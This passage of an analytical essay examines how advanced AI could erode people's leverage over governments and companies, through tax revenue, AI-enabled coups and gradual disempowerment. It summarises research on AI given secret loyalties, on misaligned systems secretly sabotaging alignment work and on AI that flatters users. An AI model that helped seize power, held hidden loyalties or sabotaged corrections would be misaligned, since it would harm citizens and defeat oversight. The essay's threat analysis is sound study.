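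Because Weigel assigned the visits at random, his result is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of countries. It is also narrower. He had to leave out one of the city's districts because of violence, and he measured what people demanded, not whether the government gave them more power. The experiment also introduced a tax, whereas AI would make existing taxes on people less important. Citizens who already have elections, courts and newspapers might keep making demands when their tax bills shrink.

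### Where AI differs from oil

Oil states still need people, and so far this has limited how independent their rulers can be. They need workers to run the wells, ports and ministries, and soldiers to guard them. They also need foreigners to buy the oil, so other governments can apply pressure with sanctions. Under full replacement, AI could do the work, and a ruler could use much of its output at home. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries that need skilled citizens. Drago and Laine expect no such limit with AI.

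Some oil states have already replaced much of their citizens' labor. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, more than four in five residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and can't vote. Rulers can deport migrants who cause trouble. The rulers still share oil income with their citizens, which suggests that a ruler may keep paying people whose work he hardly needs, at least if they are few and the country is rich.

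Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil in 1969, and it has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant in a public fund. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) likewise found that sudden resource income made some autocracies harsher but had no effect on democracies.

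Norway's government still depends on its taxpayers despite its oil wealth, so its example doesn't show what happens when a democratic government stops needing them. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, including heavy taxes on income and spending, and a fiscal rule limits how much of its oil fund it can use each year. Norway's institutions worked partly by keeping the state dependent on its citizens.

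Alaska is a closer test. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and for decades oil paid for most of the state's general budget. Alaskans kept their elections and used them to defend a yearly payment from the state's oil fund. A governor still cut the payment by about half in 2016, when oil revenue was low. But Alaska is part of a larger democracy that taxes Alaskans and protects their right to vote. A national government funded by AI revenue would have no such authority above it.

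### Whose refusal would matter

AI revenue also differs from oil revenue because it comes from companies that can lobby, move their profits or threaten to build their next data centers abroad. If AI replaced most people's work, a government that had raised most of its revenue from people could come to depend on three AI companies of equal size for more than half its budget.

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
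|---|---|---|
| Income and payroll taxes | 50 | 5 |
| Taxes on what people buy | 30 | 20 |
| Taxes on three AI firms | 1 | 60 |
| Other taxes | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Before the change, the government would have lost 10 points of revenue if a fifth of workers had refused to pay income and payroll taxes. After the change, it would lose 1 point, or 5 if every worker refused. A single AI firm that withheld its payment would have cost the government a third of a point before the change and would cost it 20 points afterward.

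Taxes on what people buy may not still give them leverage over the government if most of them live on state payments. The government would only be getting back some of its own money, and it could make up for revenue lost to a boycott by cutting the payments.

The AI firms' threat to leave also has limits. A company can choose where to build a data center, but once it is built, the government can raise taxes on it or seize it. In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon called this loss of leverage the obsolescing bargain, and foreign oil companies experienced it soon afterward. AI firms might keep their leverage longer because chips become outdated within a few years, so the firms must repeatedly decide where to put new ones. If there were many competing firms instead of three, the government could also let one leave and tax whoever took over its customers.

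Andersen and Ross's history suggests two outcomes. If AI firms keep most of the profit, as the oil companies did before the 1970s, they gain influence over the government. If the government takes most of the profit, the country looks more like a modern oil state. Ordinary taxpayers don't regain their leverage in either case, so their influence would depend on their votes.

From 1849 to 1918, Prussia tied representation to taxes. Its election law sorted voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and had equal weight, so a few rich men counted as much as the many poorer voters in the bottom class. In Essen, the owner of the Krupp steelworks was at times the only voter in the top class for city elections and so chose a third of the council. Modern democracies gave the vote to people who paid little or no tax. People keep that right when they stop earning, but a government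 that no longer needs their taxes has one less reason to respect it.

### Whether a token tax would help

Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford want researchers to study a new tax before governments lose their reasons to pass one. Their 2026 paper, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, proposes a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, the AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer bought. The tax would go to the customer's country, wherever the company keeps its computers, so Argentina or Greece could collect it without an AI industry.

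Companies could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the numbers. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway has done with oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two of these reliably, and that companies running models on their own computers could avoid the tax altogether. They suggest that countries act in groups because the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

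The tax would probably raise too little to replace taxes on work. It would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. But Anthropic, for example, gets most of its revenue from business customers. The US government collected about $4.1 trillion in income and payroll taxes from individuals in 2024. A 10% tax would raise that much only if consumers spent $41 trillion a year on tokens, which is more than the output of the American economy. The tax on each token would also shrink as prices fell. A 10% tax on a million input tokens would have raised $3 at GPT-4's price in 2023 and 25 cents at GPT-4o's price in 2024.

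The exemption for businesses also weakens one of the main arguments for taxing automation. Irwin and colleagues say such taxes should stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers. But a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, because it would be a business customer. A value-added tax, which most countries already have, would at least apply to what the firm sold to consumers, without requiring anyone to count tokens.

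Even if a tax on AI tokens raised enough money, it would do little for representation. In Kananga, tax collectors went door to door, and many people asked what they would get for paying. A few AI companies would pay the token tax, and cloud companies would check the amounts. Customers might pay slightly more without noticing, while the AI companies would deal with the government directly. The government would also collect more revenue when people used more AI, whether or not they were better off.

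A more direct remedy is to grant the government money for a limited time, as Parliament did with the king after 1688. Britain's income tax still expires every April unless Parliament renews it. If taxes on AI firms became a government's main source of income and expired in the same way, the government would need elected representatives to renew them every year, even if voters paid almost none of the money. This would work only if officials refused to collect the taxes without a vote by those representatives.

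## How rulers' need for soldiers and officials limits them

A ruler who wants to collect an illegal tax needs tax collectors, and they may refuse. The same is true of almost any other order. A president who wants to shut down parliament needs lawyers to draft the decree, commanders to pass on his orders, soldiers to block the doors and technicians to cut off the broadcasts. Any of them can refuse, delay, warn a reporter or join the other side.

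Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is less than 1%. For a plot that needs 20 people, that chance is 82%.

However, people don't decide independently. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coups in Ghana, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join whichever side will win. If a radio broadcast persuades them that a coup has succeeded, nearly all of them may accept it. If they learn that other units are refusing, the coup can collapse within hours. The need for many people's cooperation therefore protects a country best when those people can find out what the others are doing.

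### What rulers pay for loyalty

Rulers can also buy cooperation. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues outlined selectorate theory, which describes whom rulers pay and how, in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001) and set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power. To do so, each ruler needs the support of a group called the winning coalition. Its members come from the selectorate, the larger group of everyone with a chance of joining. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but the winning coalition consisted only of the Republican Guard and Saddam's clan.

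Suppose a ruler can either divide $1 billion among the supporters he needs or spend it on clean water and clinics worth $2,000 to every citizen. If he needs a million supporters, each would get $1,000 in cash and would rather have the water and clinics. If he needs 100, each would get $10 million and would rather have the cash. Rulers who need many supporters therefore tend to provide public goods, such as health care and fair courts, which benefit everyone. Rulers who need few rely on private favors, such as monopolies and permission to take bribes.

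How much a ruler must pay for loyalty also depends on how easily he or a rival could find other supporters. Suppose a challenger offers to share the whole $1 billion among 100 supporters, or $10 million each. If only 200 officers could fill those places, an officer who defects has an even chance of getting one, so the offer is worth $5 million to him on average. If two million people could fill them, his chance is one in 20,000 and the offer is worth $500. A real challenger would promise his first supporters a place, so a ruler has to pay more than this. But the difference between the two cases helps explain why Soviet leaders, who could promote almost anyone, found it easy to replace disloyal officials.

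AI could change both numbers. A system that can do a colonel's job reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs. Even if the colonel keeps his job, he becomes easier to replace, so the ruler can pay him less to stay loyal. Under the theory, a ruler who needed nobody would have no reason to provide clinics or bribes. No ruler has been in that position. Even King Leopold II of Belgium, who ran the Congo as his private property, depended on an armed force.

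### Whether the size of the coalition matters

The evidence for selectorate theory is mixed. The 2003 book reported that countries with large coalitions do better on many measures, even after allowing for how democratic they are. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that a statistical mistake had in effect left democracy out of the comparison. When Clarke and Stone corrected it, 28 of 70 results were no longer statistically significant and another five reversed direction. The book credited the largest coalitions with about 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which they found was more than four times too high.

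Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide. Later, in *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) found that their new measure generally did better than eight standard ones on 30 kinds of government policy. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises a more basic problem: in a dictatorship without working rules for choosing a leader, it is hard to say who belongs to either group.

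This dispute matters for AI because, besides large coalitions, democracies have courts, a free press and habits of lawful government, which might still restrain a ruler who no longer needed broad support.

Small coalitions also make a government fragile. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarizes research on regimes from 1789 to 2020. An otherwise average regime that relied on one social group had about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year, versus less than 4% for one that relied on ten or more. Having more supporters reduced the risk of popular uprisings but not of coups. A narrow regime often collapses when a key group of insiders withdraws its support, and a ruler who replaced those insiders with obedient AI would remove that danger.

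### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers who needed millions of soldiers may have had to offer them something in return. Men forced to serve could demand political rights, and governments had reason to fear a revolt by men they had trained and armed. In 1918, the last year of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly because it could draft men at 18.

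In *The martial origins of democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2017) used data from many countries since the Napoleonic Wars and found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only during wars. They found no support for the common belief that conscript armies protect democracies from coups.

The wartime result fits the dependence argument, because soldiers have the most leverage when the army is fighting. But many countries conscripted men without giving them much say in government. Prussia did so throughout the seven decades when its three-class election law favored the rich. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874, three decades before it had an elected national parliament. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. People have also gained the vote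 without serving as soldiers, as women did in New Zealand in 1893.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It attributes the growth of mass armies to railroads, which could move and supply huge numbers of men, and their decline to weapons that can strike precisely from a distance. The US armed forces had about 12 million members in 1945, nearly 9% of the population. They now have about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4%.

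Western democracies did not take away people's right to vote when they stopped needing mass armies. This is evidence against a strong version of the dependence argument, in which people keep their rights only as long as rulers need them as soldiers. However, these governments still had other reasons to listen to their citizens, because they needed workers and taxpayers, and their smaller armies still consisted of people who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

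### Berlin in 1920 and Myanmar in 2021

In March 1920, the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with about 5,000 troops. The army's leaders made the coup possible by refusing to fight these troops, and Germany's elected government fled. But senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike by millions of workers stopped the trains and cut off gas and electricity. These refusals forced Kapp to give up after four days.

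Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, after the party it supported lost an election. Doctors stopped work within days, and hundreds of thousands of teachers, railway workers and other public employees joined them. Several thousand soldiers and police officers deserted. The generals had strikers arrested and demonstrators shot, and they continued to receive income from natural gas. They lost much of the country to armed opponents but were still in power five years later.

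Kapp had few troops and needed the state to work immediately, whereas Myanmar's generals could let hospitals and schools fail as long as most of their soldiers obeyed. A ruler who had obedient machines instead of soldiers could therefore outlast a strike by nearly everyone else.

### Coups with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. The three main dangers they see are that developers or officials could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of the law, that someone could give the systems secret loyalties, and that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours also describes how a country or company with a large lead in hacking could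 take over or disable many military AI systems at once.

Hadshar's examples of large undertakings include the Manhattan Project, with 130,000 people, and Amazon, with 1.5 million. Not all of these people could have used their position to object. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb until the United States dropped one. A leader who divides a secret project into small enough steps can already get people to work on it without their informed consent. AI could also replace many of the people who have to know the whole project's purpose.

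Seizing power has always taken fewer people than running a country. Hadshar acknowledges that a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene. In 1969, Muammar Gaddafi and about 70 other soldiers overthrew the king of Libya while he was abroad. But their new government still needed the rest of the army, the ministries and the oil industry to accept it. Kapp took Berlin easily but failed to win this kind of acceptance. AI would therefore reduce plotters' need for acceptance more than it would reduce the number of plotters. That could make coups possible in mature democracies, where they almost never happen.

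Machines also need people to maintain and supply them. In the early 2010s, the US Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Data centers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. These workers could refuse to help, but their refusal might take effect too late. A drone that already has fuel and weapons can fly today even if its mechanic stays home next week, so the need for maintenance limits a long occupation more than a coup that takes one night.

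A plotter must also be able to trust the AI. Hadshar points out that people who worry about misaligned AI might hesitate to use it for a coup, because it could turn on them. This protection would weaken as developers got better at making AI follow instructions, unless they also taught it which instructions to refuse.

### How far armies and governments have automated

As of late 2026, no government could hold its capital with machines alone. Drones were causing most casualties in Ukraine by 2025, but people flew most of them and supplied them with batteries and explosives. Some Ukrainian units had attacked Russian positions using only drones and ground robots, while the operators stayed farther back. These machines are better at killing than at other tasks a coup requires, such as searching a building or arresting a judge.

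US military rules allow more automation. In a 2012 directive, updated in 2023, the Pentagon called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

Governments have mostly used AI to assist their staff. In December 2025, the Pentagon began offering a commercial chatbot to about three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. AI agents can now do a growing share of digital work, but robots are much further behind at physical work. Rulers could therefore stop needing many clerks and analysts, including those who watch the population, well before they can do without soldiers. In 1920, AI agents might have helped Kapp run the ministries, but he would still have needed workers to drive the trains.

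### AI systems that refuse

AI could restore some of the protection it removes if developers build it to refuse unlawful orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to think of itself as one or more of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The document also lists a few things Claude must never do, however persuasive the argument, and one of them is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

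In less obvious cases, Claude should ask whether someone is gaining power fairly and openly, and whether elections, courts or the press can hold them to account. It may not have the facts to answer. A general staging a coup and a general trying to stop one could both claim to be defending the constitution and give Claude similar instructions.

People can refuse an order, delay it, leak it or change sides, but Claude's constitution mainly allows open refusal. It says Claude should not secretly hold back effort and should normally raise concerns or decline a task instead of taking drastic action on its own. Anthropic wants this caution because Claude often lacks context, someone could deceive it with false evidence, and its mistakes could recur across many conversations. These reasons are good, but a refusal that no one else hears about does little to warn the public. If Singh is right about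 how coups fail, soldiers and officials need to know that others are refusing.

Many copies of one model also provide less protection than many people. If 500 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of refusing an order, at least one almost certainly will. 500 copies of a model with the same 1% chance will tend to make the same choice when given the same order, so the chance that any of them refuses could stay close to 1%. But if the model reliably refuses, the plotter loses all 500 copies at once.

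*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that people usually reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. A model can stop a coup by refusing to help, even if it has no conscience. But a company can retrain a model that refuses, and a commander has no comparable way to change a soldier's conscience.

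A government can also look for a more obedient model. Anthropic's constitution does not fully apply to some of its specialized models, and other developers don't have to follow it. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The US government told agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said also restricted those uses. A government could avoid negotiating with developers by retraining an open-weight model.

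Hadshar suggests training AI to follow the law, testing whether it will help with power grabs, and auditing it for secret loyalties. If governments required these measures for every military AI system, protection would depend less on one company's choices. She also warns that giving officials more control over AI companies could make coups harder for companies but easier for officials. Whether an AI refused to help with a coup would still depend on the engineers who train it and the auditors who inspect it. A plotter might have to win over or replace a few hundred specialists instead of an army.

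## How competition could push people out without anyone seizing power

Ordinary decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them could add up to a loss of human control over society. This gradual disempowerment doesn't require a plan that others might discover, as replacing an army with machines would. *Gradual Disempowerment* sets out the argument in six steps.

### The six steps

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. Markets reward whatever sells, and states have survived for centuries while treating most of their subjects badly.

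They then distinguish explicit control, which people exercise deliberately when they vote, sue or choose what to buy, from implicit control, which people have because they are needed. A company that opens a mine in a remote place must offer good wages, housing and a doctor, or no miners will come. Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

| | Explicit control | Implicit control | How AI could weaken both |
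|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People choose what to buy and where to invest | Companies must offer terms that workers accept | AI does the work, and people without wages buy less |
| Culture | People choose what to read, watch and believe | Ideas need living people to spread them | AI produces, recommends and discusses most of it |
| State | People vote, protest and go to court | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI companies pay the taxes, and AI systems carry out orders |

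As the systems come to need people less, implicit control weakens, and so does explicit control, because much of it depends on implicit control. A boycott works only if customers have money, and most of them earn it by working. A vote changes little if the officials who should act on it have handed their work to AI systems that voters can't follow.

AI could also respond more effectively to incentives that already harm people. Casinos make much of their money from gamblers who can't stop. Their staff can spot only some of these gamblers, and some employees would rather send them home. An AI system that tailored its offers to each player could find far more of them, and it wouldn't try to send them home unless its developers had trained it to.

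Losses in one system then cause losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier and on media that present automation as progress. People who want the government to protect their jobs then face a richer opponent and a less sympathetic public.

How far this goes depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point lost in either the economy or politics leads to a loss of half a point in the other. The first loss takes away 5 points of political influence, which takes away another 2.5 in the economy. Each further loss is smaller, and the totals level off at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each point lost in one system led to a loss of a full point in the other, the losses would continue until people had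 no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe this feedback without estimating its strength. Davidson, who disputes much of their argument, asked why systems that serve people well today would not reinforce each other in the good direction instead, as when a prosperous public elects a government that protects its prosperity.

The last step is disempowerment, which could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of resources but may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need to survive, for example because AI companies outbid farmers for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. The case for relative disempowerment is much stronger, because people would starve in an extremely rich economy only if nobody with any control over its resources were both willing and able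 to spend a small part of them on food.

The argument about culture adds the most to older accounts of labor and taxation. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them have usually spread less as a result. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, a harmful belief could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared. Davidson thinks this is one of the best points in the paper.

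### How one company stops checking its AI

Suppose ten companies run payroll for employers. AI calculates everyone's pay and taxes, and each company spends $40 a year per employee on people who check the results. Without these checks, late payments and wrong tax bills would cost the average employee $60 a year. The payroll company would have to refund only $10 of that, because most people would not trace the mistake or bother to complain.

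| Cost per employee per year | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human checkers | $40 | $0 |
| Refunds paid by the payroll company | $0 | $10 |
| Losses that employees bear themselves | $0 | $50 |
| Total | $40 | $60 |

One company drops its checks, saves $30 per employee and cuts its price by $20. Employers start switching to it because they get the lower price, while their staff bear most of the harm from mistakes. A manager at one of the other nine companies wants to keep the checks, and she is right that they prevent more harm than they cost. But her company is losing customers, so she has her staff check one payment in ten, then only the payments people complain about, and finally none. Once all ten companies have dropped their checks, competition lowers the price employers pay by the full $30, while each employee loses $50.

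The continuity critique is right so far, because economists have known for about a century how to deal with externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a deal. If the law made payroll companies pay for all $60 of the damage, they would lose money by dropping a $40 check.

The remedy stops working when the checkers are no longer useful. Suppose a better AI system reduces the damage from mistakes to $5 per employee. The company now has good reason to lay off its checkers, and employees are hardly worse off. A competitor's AI then starts renegotiating contracts every hour, so the company stops waiting for its managers' monthly meeting and lets its own AI negotiate too. After ten years, nobody at the company knows how to run a payroll. The managers still have the authority to switch the system off, but several million people would miss their next payday if they did.

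The company's owners may not gain for long either. Butterick calls AI a "poisoned chalice" for the businesses that adopt it. If a company can produce its output with rented AI, its competitors and newcomers with lower costs can too, and prices fall. He expects AI developers to let their customers find the profitable uses and then enter those markets themselves. He also points out that companies can cut staff before AI works well. In early 2026, one technology company's shares rose nearly 25% after its chief executive laid off 40% of the employees and attributed the cuts to AI.

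Laws that restrict who may own a business can slow this down. Most American states forbid lawyers from sharing their fees with nonlawyers, so Butterick expects law firms to survive as separate companies, though perhaps only a handful of large ones.

Stock trading has already gone through a similar change. In the 2000s, trading firms handed more decisions to software because slower firms got worse prices. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, sent out many unintended orders. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, and a competitor later took it over. After a sudden crash in 2010, regulators and exchanges had begun pausing trading in any share whose price moves too far too fast. The pause applies to everyone at once, so no firm loses business by slowing down. A government can impose such a rule on companies within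 its borders, but not on all other governments.

### Corporations as slow machines

People compared companies to badly designed AI well before 2025. In a 2017 essay, Ted Chiang argued that technology executives who feared an AI pursuing one goal regardless of the damage were describing how their own companies pursued growth. The same year, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as a very old and slow kind of AI. Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of language models with markets and bureaucracies belongs to the same tradition.

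These comparisons fit an important part of the argument, the claim that an organization can pursue aims none of its members would choose. Kulveit has said that the people nominally in charge of a company or a state often serve it more than they control it. A chief executive who gave up half the profits to protect the staff would probably lose the job.

A company still needs employees, so even a ruthless one can't do so much harm to people that nobody is left to work for it. AI could remove this limit by replacing them. The company would also get faster, since it wouldn't have to wait for people to read, discuss and agree.

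Butterick argues that AI, as a new technology, creates risks of its own, such as easier hacking. As what he calls a capitalist instrument, it also speeds up trends that began with the Industrial Revolution, including the flow of income from workers to owners. He compares the political damage to the Grand Canyon, which a river carved without anyone intending it.

Butterick's own forecast depends on more than existing trends speeding up. He expects AI companies to calm the public by giving people "goodies," perhaps including food and health care. People would then tend to side with the companies against the government. The First Amendment bars the government from cutting off someone's unemployment benefits for criticizing it, but a company could stop giving goodies to its critics. Butterick doubts that workers could resist as they did a century ago, because industry and workers still needed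 each other then, even as they fought. He presents AI as a continuation of capitalism, but his point about workers is the dependence argument.

### How rivalry between states shapes them from within

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition can force societies to adopt a technology, along with the institutions that suit it, whether or not their members like the result. Societies that refuse may lose wars or markets to those that don't. Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel applied this reasoning to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They argue that competition between states, which have no authority above them, affects how each is organized internally, and that technology helps determine which kind of organization succeeds.

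Poland is an example of how competition can destroy a state that values its members' consent. In the eighteenth century, any deputy could end a session of its parliament and cancel everything passed in it. This veto protected nobles from their king but made it very hard to raise taxes for an army. Russia, Prussia and Austria, which had no such rule, bribed deputies to use it. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, too late to build up its defenses, and by 1795 the three powers had divided the whole country among themselves.

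Competition has also favored ordinary people. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, told Rob Wiblin that democracy came from competitive pressure, not moral enlightenment. On his account, countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Garfinkel had pointed out in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that democracy has been rare for most of recorded history and spread widely only after industrialization. He worried that it could become rare again if the conditions that favored it disappear.

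Duvenaud's explanation oversimplifies the history, since Prussia and Russia also built mass armies without giving most people much say. But if he is even partly right, AI could reverse the competitive pressure. A country that spent heavily on schools, elections and slow public debate would gain no military or economic strength from them, while its rivals could spend the same money on chips and weapons.

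AI researchers had described parts of this process too. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined AI systems that pursue whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, until the figures have little to do with what people want. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other faster than anyone can follow and gradually use up resources people need. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this work in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their main addition is the connection between the economy, culture and the state.

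### Why some people might keep power

Davidson disagrees about where this process ends. He thinks that unless AI is misaligned, the owners of the machines will keep their income and therefore their power, including the power to decide which AI-made films and articles succeed. He also expects that people who fall for addictive or manipulative material will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

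His point about the state is more persuasive. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps several dozen people run them. If AI does what its users intend, each of these people could get very good, honest advice from it about where events were heading. If it predicted that they would all lose power, they would have strong reasons to make a deal. Because they would deal with each other repeatedly, anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate.

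Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. The process looks most distinctive if AI systems persistently fail to serve people well without seeking power. In that case, he argues, companies could set millions of AI systems to work on correcting the fault. The systems would either correct it or secretly sabotage the effort, and sabotage would make this an ordinary AI takeover. He also thinks much of the work on the problem can wait, because a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond. Finally, he questions whether handing decisions to AI is always a loss, since well-aligned systems might make better decisions than people do.

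Davidson guesses that a future where alignment is solved but everyone loses power anyway is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is a personal judgment, with no data behind it. If someone put the chance of each of the other two outcomes at 10%, the chance of everyone losing power this way would be 1% by his ratio.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. The companies stop selling honest systems because those systems make them look bad, and eventually their own executives hear only what they want to hear. Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude gives some support to one part of this story, because users gave above-average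 ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their judgment.

### Whether AI aligned to its users is enough

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even if developers could align AI to particular people or groups, civilization might still move toward outcomes nobody wants, such as "growth for growth's sake." Kulveit replied to Davidson that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicting wishes tolerably well, he thinks people could still lose power. He accepts that people would be safe if it meant that AI acts on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but that standard is far more demanding, and no developer knows how to meet it.

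Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, ministers would approve its proposals but have little real power. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and he expected that citizens and much of the state would resist. Davidson replied that the ministers could foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal duties, which include protecting its people.

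Kulveit gave the British monarchy as an example of power that became merely formal. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much they collect or what happens to the money. One critic objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and other opponents drove out James II. That is true of the seventeenth century, but the later decline was quieter. No monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708, although the power to refuse still exists. Similarly, the managers still have the authority to switch off their payroll system, but they can't practically use it.

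Another co-author gave a better answer to the claim that leaders would see the danger and stop. A leader might see it and still accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gives up control of his AI. Anyone who accepts gains an immediate advantage, which puts pressure on rivals who would have preferred to refuse. Leaders who try to cooperate also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no division they all consider fair.

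A defender of the argument framed the disagreement as a contest between two groups, each made up of people and AI. The people in group A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible within a week. The people in group B ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. If only the more powerful group survives the week, the defender expects group A to survive, but its people will no longer be in control.

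A critic answered that group B's people could stay in charge without giving up much, because their AI could compete just as hard while leaving them the final say over how to use what it gained. If alignment were still unsolved, group B might have to stop for a month to work on it. Suppose its position in the race is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It would still win after the delay only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a chance of one in three. If the month's work succeeds half the time, this one-time delay cuts group B's chance of winning and staying in control from one in two to one in six, which is a serious loss.

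The two sides therefore differ on whether keeping humans in control causes a one-time loss or permanently slows growth. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and only group B keeps humans in control. If group B loses 5% at the start and then grows as fast as group A, it keeps almost 49% of the total forever. If group A grows by 20% a year and group B by only 15%, group B's share falls to about 22% after 30 years and to 1.4% after a century. Even a small continuing reduction in growth eventually leaves people with almost nothing, unless the groups agree on limits.

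The evidence doesn't yet show how much human owners would hold companies back. An owner who only collects the profits hardly holds a company back, but one who wants to understand and approve its decisions slows it down every day. Davidson's case is strong for owners who are content with the income, but weaker for anyone who wants to keep making the decisions.

A possible solution is to give everyone an AI that faithfully represents their interests. A commenter discussing *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* noted that Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would solve the problem, but couldn't tell why. They might doubt that everyone would get such an AI, or they might think it would fail even if everyone did. The first reason raises familiar political questions about who can afford AI and who controls its supply, so only the second would make gradual disempowerment a separate problem.

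Davidson agrees with the paper that most people could lose nearly all their influence without a coup, but disagrees about whether a small elite would lose its influence too. The difference may matter little to someone who owns no part of an AI company.

### Whether the process has already begun

People who take gradual disempowerment seriously disagree about how new it is. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant objected that proponents of the idea overestimate how much control people already have. The participant argued that if most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to shut down a data center, they could not reliably make it happen, that companies already ignore laws, and that a few people already hold much of the power. The participant concluded that the process "isn't a new thing" and that AI had so far had little to do with it.

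A defender of the argument disagreed about the last few years but accepted much of the rest. He saw gradual disempowerment as a continuation of a longer trend that includes older technologies for turning money into influence, such as marketing tools. He contrasted this with Duvenaud's view that things change once people become redundant. Someone else doubted that citizens are so powerless, because a large enough majority in the US Congress can pass a law against almost anything. But its members must agree and act on what their voters want, and the first participant thought unequal power often prevents that.

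The data center example shows that people have less explicit control than democratic theory suggests, and AI did not cause that. It provides little evidence about implicit control. The company that owns the data center can ignore a majority of citizens, but it still needs some of them to build and run the center and buy what it produces.

Each view could be right about a different stage. Under partial replacement, people would lose influence for reasons that Marx, Winner or a trade union organizer would recognize, and much of the loss could happen at this stage. Full replacement would remove whatever leverage remained, which has no precedent in the history of corporations, markets or states.

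The disagreement also affects when to act. If the process is already under way, people can study it in existing companies and test remedies such as liability for automated mistakes. If the decisive change comes only when people are redundant, a remedy that works today could fail then, and people would have little leverage left to demand another.

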